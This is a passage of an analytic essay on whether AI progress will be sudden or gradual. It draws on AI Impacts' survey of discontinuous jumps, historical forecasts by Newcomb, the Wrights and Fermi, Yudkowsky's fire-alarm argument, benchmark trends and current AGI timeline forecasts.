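AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 10 feet a year and a new bridge was 1,500 feet longer than the trend predicted, the jump would be 150 years. The investigation calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A jump is robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

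The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. The group counted 88 jumps from 63 separate events, and 39 of the jumps were large. The researchers chose areas where they thought they might find jumps, so the 15 in 38 figure can't be taken as the rate for technology in general.

Many of the 63 events were small or doubtful. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted only ten that produced a large and robust jump:

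- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), in ship size
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, in the speed of messages
- the Paris Gun (1918), in the altitude people could reach with a projectile
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge (1931), in bridge span
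- the first nuclear weapons (1945), in the power of explosives for their weight
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1958), in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a ceramic superconductor (1987), in the temperature at which superconductors work

A measure can jump well before the invention is dependable. *AI Impacts*, a collection of the group's results, gives the 1858 transatlantic cable a jump of 2,085 years, because messages had previously crossed by ship and ships had improved slowly. But the cable failed within weeks, and there was no lasting connection until 1866.

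The Flyer is not on the list, and the airplane appears only in 1919, after a world war had turned aviation into an industry. This fits Christiano's account of how inventions become important. But the 1919 transatlantic flight also shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. Airplanes had been gaining range for years without shortening the Atlantic crossing, but as soon as one could fly the whole way, it was much faster than any ship.

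An important invention can also arrive without a sudden jump in the result people care about most. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not produce even ten years' worth of progress at once in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

The definition works less well for fields that already progress quickly. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a 1,024-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump requires one of about 10³⁰. An AI breakthrough could be shocking and still fall far short of "large" under this definition.

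### Whether AI should be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers arguments that progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) might jump even if progress in most technologies doesn't. The group found none of them convincing but left the matter open. It apparently wrote the page before finishing the survey, since the page mentions only about five verified jumps.

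According to one of these arguments, a version of the missing-idea claim, intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would gain nearly everything at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

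Another argument is that a new kind of technology can start at a high level. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AI Impacts left such first appearances out of its count because any measure makes an infinite jump when it first rises from zero. It argued that if the new ability mattered, some older and broader measure would jump as well. An AI that suddenly transformed the economy, for example, would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit.

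This is a reasonable way to separate important beginnings from trivial ones, but it makes the survey a somewhat weaker reply to Yudkowsky. He was talking about inventions that go from not working to working, and the survey sets those cases aside. The broader measure might also jump too late to serve as a warning.

AI Impacts also argued that quickly running many copies of a human-level AI would not by itself create a jump in the world's total intelligence, though it could make an existing jump bigger. The group reasoned that all software can be copied quickly. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

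### AI's record since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried but failed to find a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, but Yudkowsky said he knew little about the years before the final step and often expected the same trends to continue. Christiano did say that slow growth in the AI industry would count against his view, and Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single project to build human-level AI would be weak evidence for it.

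Recent spending supports Christiano's view. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but the scale looks much closer to that of an industry than to that of the Wright brothers' bicycle shop.

The best broad measure of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the highest score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The score has grown by about 15 points a year since 2024, which is faster than before, but without a single leap.

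Scores on individual tests look very different. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50 percent in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April). It then reported 30.16 percent in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different supporting software, so the higher figure does not show a further gain over time.

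Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

and that three tests have difficulties of 0, 4 and 8. As ability rises from 2 to 6, the scores are:

| Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 67% |

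The average score rises by 17 points at each step, while the medium test score rises from 12 to 88 percent in two steps. Scores on the easy and hard tests hardly change because models already get nearly everything right on the easy test and still get very little right on the hard one.

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this model surprisingly well. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose roughly threefold a month in the four months or so to 24 July, and about 2.7-fold a month in the six weeks from then to 3 September. The results can be explained without a sudden new ability, although three scores from different models are not much evidence, and companies may have worked on this kind of problem once the test was public.

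Yudkowsky could accept all of this. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his position, progress that looks gradual on a measure found later may still look sudden on the measures people cared about at the time. For a company that needs a system to succeed nine times in ten, going from 12 to 88 percent could turn a useless product into a nearly usable one. Yudkowsky also predicted in 2021 that AI would pass through the human range on narrow tasks more and more quickly, and ARC-AGI-3 fits that prediction. But ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence against Christiano, who expected AI to take years to cross that range, instead of the decades it took in chess and Go.

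Epoch found that the best score on the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Reasoning models appeared the same year and may have caused the change, though spending was rising too. If they were the cause, a new method in a crowded field made AI improve faster without a sudden jump.

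## Why a past invention says little about the date of the next one

Researchers can apply the waiting-time test only to a finished invention whose parts they can identify, and nobody has built human-level AI. They may already know many of the parts it needs, but they can't tell whether their list is complete.

### A list of missing parts from 1901

In September 1901, two years before the Wrights flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out in his article *Is the Airship Coming?* that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

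His scaling rule is correct, but he drew too strong a conclusion from it. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes about 11 times the power (8 × 1.4) from an engine eight times as heavy, so the engine needs about 40 percent more power for its weight. By Chanute's and Wilbur Wright's figures, the best engines had improved about sixfold by that measure in the previous fifteen years.

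Newcomb wanted a metal sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The glider the Wrights flew that summer was made of wood, cloth and wire, and weighed about a third of a pound per square foot of wing. A wing as large as Newcomb's would have needed a heavier frame, but carrying one man didn't require a wing that large. The Wrights were already using a good enough substitute for the part Newcomb thought was missing.

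Newcomb also argued from the history of invention. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle, and the task turned out to be impossible. Someone imagining the coming century in 1800 would probably have included flying machines but not the railway or the telephone. He concluded that the problems people had studied longest were not the ones they solved. This pattern may have been real, but he drew the wrong conclusion about flight from it.

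In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight, Simon Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever stop without falling, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. The Wrights had landed nearly 1,000 glides the year before. In the same 1903 article, quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces that let people fly between continents. He was much surer that existing parts were inadequate. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his view that "no possible combination" of known substances, machines and forces would make a practical long-distance flying machine.

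### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether the list is complete. Suppose that once all the parts of an invention exist, it follows within ten years with a probability of 0.75, roughly the share that Potter found for inventions after 1900. The chance of human-level AI within ten years is then

(chance that the parts exist × 0.75) + (chance that a part is missing × chance that it arrives and somebody uses it in time)

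| Chance that the parts exist | What those cases contribute | Total if a missing part has a 10% chance of arriving and being used in time | Total if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Two people can accept the same history of invention and still give forecasts of 0.685 and 0.23. Both get the 0.75 from that history, but they disagree about whether the parts of human-level AI exist, and they can't learn that from the airplane or the telephone.

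Years of failure provide some evidence. Suppose somebody in 2016 gave an even chance that all the parts already existed. If they did, there was only a 25 percent chance that human-level AI would still be missing ten years later. If a part was missing throughout, its absence was certain. The chance that the parts were complete in 2016 therefore falls to

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2

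But this conclusion is about the parts available in 2016. Researchers have since gained the Transformer and far more compute, so the chance that all the necessary parts now exist could be much higher.

### What Wilbur Wright and Fermi expected

Inventors have also misjudged their own work. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. According to Aviation Quotations, he added that because of this mistake he had avoided making predictions ever since.

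Wilbur was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and the brothers' accounts of it vary. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the prediction as a thousand years, and Time repeats that version as Wilbur's prediction.

The accounts agree that Wilbur was discouraged in 1901, when his glider produced too little lift and the brothers doubted they would continue. But his lecture to the engineers that September was much more hopeful, so his remark to Orville may have expressed disappointment more than a considered forecast.

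Enrico Fermi's doubts are better documented, although the account also relies on memory. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking the physicist Isidor Rabi early in 1939 to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible and that they should keep the idea secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said the possibility was remote and put it at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that they might die of it. About a month later, Szilard and Zinn saw the neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

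Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions. So they disagreed partly about how to act on a ten percent chance.

The same physicists soon became too optimistic and believed for a time that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction. Fermi made this mistake within six months of being too doubtful about the neutrons.

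Ernest Rutherford was more careful in 1933 than people usually remember. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he called atomic power moonshine "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right, given that condition, since nobody yet knew about fission. But the condition also means his statement can't help anyone predict when the means or knowledge might change.

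### Yudkowsky's inference

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) cites Wright and Fermi to argue that an important technology often seems decades away a few years before it arrives. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75 percent of students who were alone, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, apparently because nobody wanted to look foolish. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment, and Yudkowsky expects no sign of approaching AGI to be clear enough to let people respond that way.

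He thinks that when experts say "fifty years", they often mean only that they can't see how to do the thing, which can be true fifty years before someone does it or two years before. To know that AGI is decades away, they would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard those pieces are to get, and they probably won't know that until all the pieces have been found. Most people know less than the leading project does, so they will find out even later.

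Researchers may also judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers was asked to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 percent. Within months a paper reported about 70 percent, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

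The panel's hesitation is an equally good reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is decades away and confident claims that it is close. Yudkowsky says he is not claiming to know that AGI is imminent.

A reader of the essay compared forecasting an invention to guessing how many rolls it will take for a 20-sided die to show a 1. The average number of rolls still to come is always 20, so "20 more" is the best possible forecast even just before the final roll. An expert who says "fifty years" two years before an invention may likewise have made a reasonable estimate from the information available.

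Inventors sometimes have better information than the die player. Fermi could predict when his pile would sustain a chain reaction because he knew what he was building and what quantity to measure.

### Which failures people remember

*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, largely accepts their conclusion but argues that these stories support it less well than the two men suggest. Ord and Yudkowsky both use Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights as examples, probably because they were looking for failed predictions.

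Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts about technology. If they are right 99 percent of the time, 10 forecasts failed, and if they are right 1 percent of the time, 990 did. A writer could find four failed forecasts in either case, so four examples are very weak evidence of how reliable experts are.

The reply also suggests that Fermi may not have made a mistake. If he was good at judging probabilities, one in ten of the things he considered 10 percent likely should have happened. A commenter objected that the estimate still shows how little Fermi knew, since he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one. Both points can be true, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still have too little information to be useful.

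Kokotajlo made a stronger objection in the same discussion, which was that selected examples are informative if they come from a small pool. If there have been only 100 inventions as important as the airplane and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2 percent of such inventions did. He also suggested checking how many of the jumps that AI Impacts found had surprised people at the time. The group chose them because they departed from a trend, so they would be a less biased sample than a collection of failed predictions.

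People have also predicted success much too early. In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader complained that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Moravec's 1976 forecast was also too early, as was the one made by the organizers of the 1991 conversation contest. Such mistakes may be as common as excessive doubt, but none of these writers counts both.

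### Why AI has no single arrival date

People disagreed for years about whether the airplane had succeeded, even though it had visibly left the ground. Nearly five years after the Wrights' first success, the Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not believe people had made very great practical progress in flight.

The disagreement over AI is likely to be worse because people do not agree on what would count. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists abilities that people once thought would show AGI was imminent, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have since reached these milestones without convincing most people AGI was close. A future historian applying the waiting-time test to AI could therefore choose from many end dates, each giving a different wait.

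The start date is also unclear if compute is the limiting part. Fission had a discovery date, but compute has no equivalent because companies buy it in growing amounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their capital spending by 77 percent in 2026.

Suppose human-level AI needs 100 times as much compute as companies can buy today, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. If spending stays level, companies reach that amount in about 13 years. If spending also rises by 77 percent a year, they reach it in about five. The date depends heavily on investors, who may spend more when AI improves and less when it disappoints.

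### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems now do part of AI research, whereas the Wrights' engine could not help them design a rudder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software in May 2026. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

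OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The model did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The ability to write code is therefore a poor measure of how much of a research project AI can do.

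Even if AI does a large share of the work, the part left to people limits the speedup. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 percent, it would go five times as fast.

The larger effect would come from feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Suppose researchers have ten years of work left at their present pace. If their pace rises by 30 percent each year, they finish in a little over five years. But the remaining problems may also become harder. If the pace instead falls by 10 percent each year, they never finish, because the total work done, 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, approaches 10 without reaching it. Waiting times from earlier inventions don't show which effect will be stronger in AI.

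### How people forecast AI now

A common way to forecast a date is to extend a measured trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. METR later measured a length of at least 16 hours for a model it evaluated in March 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings, which would bring AI there near the end of 2027 at the faster rate and near the end of 2029 at the slower rate.

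The starting point is only a lower bound, and extending the trend also assumes that no necessary part is missing. Even a system that could complete year-long software projects half the time might not match people at other intellectual work.

Other forecasts combine the predictions of many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032.

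Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasts for narrower goals give earlier dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60 percent chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, a September 2026 article in Exame, describes a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

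The way a question is asked can change the answer even more. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group was asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and its answer was 121 years. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the second group had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations and then felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.
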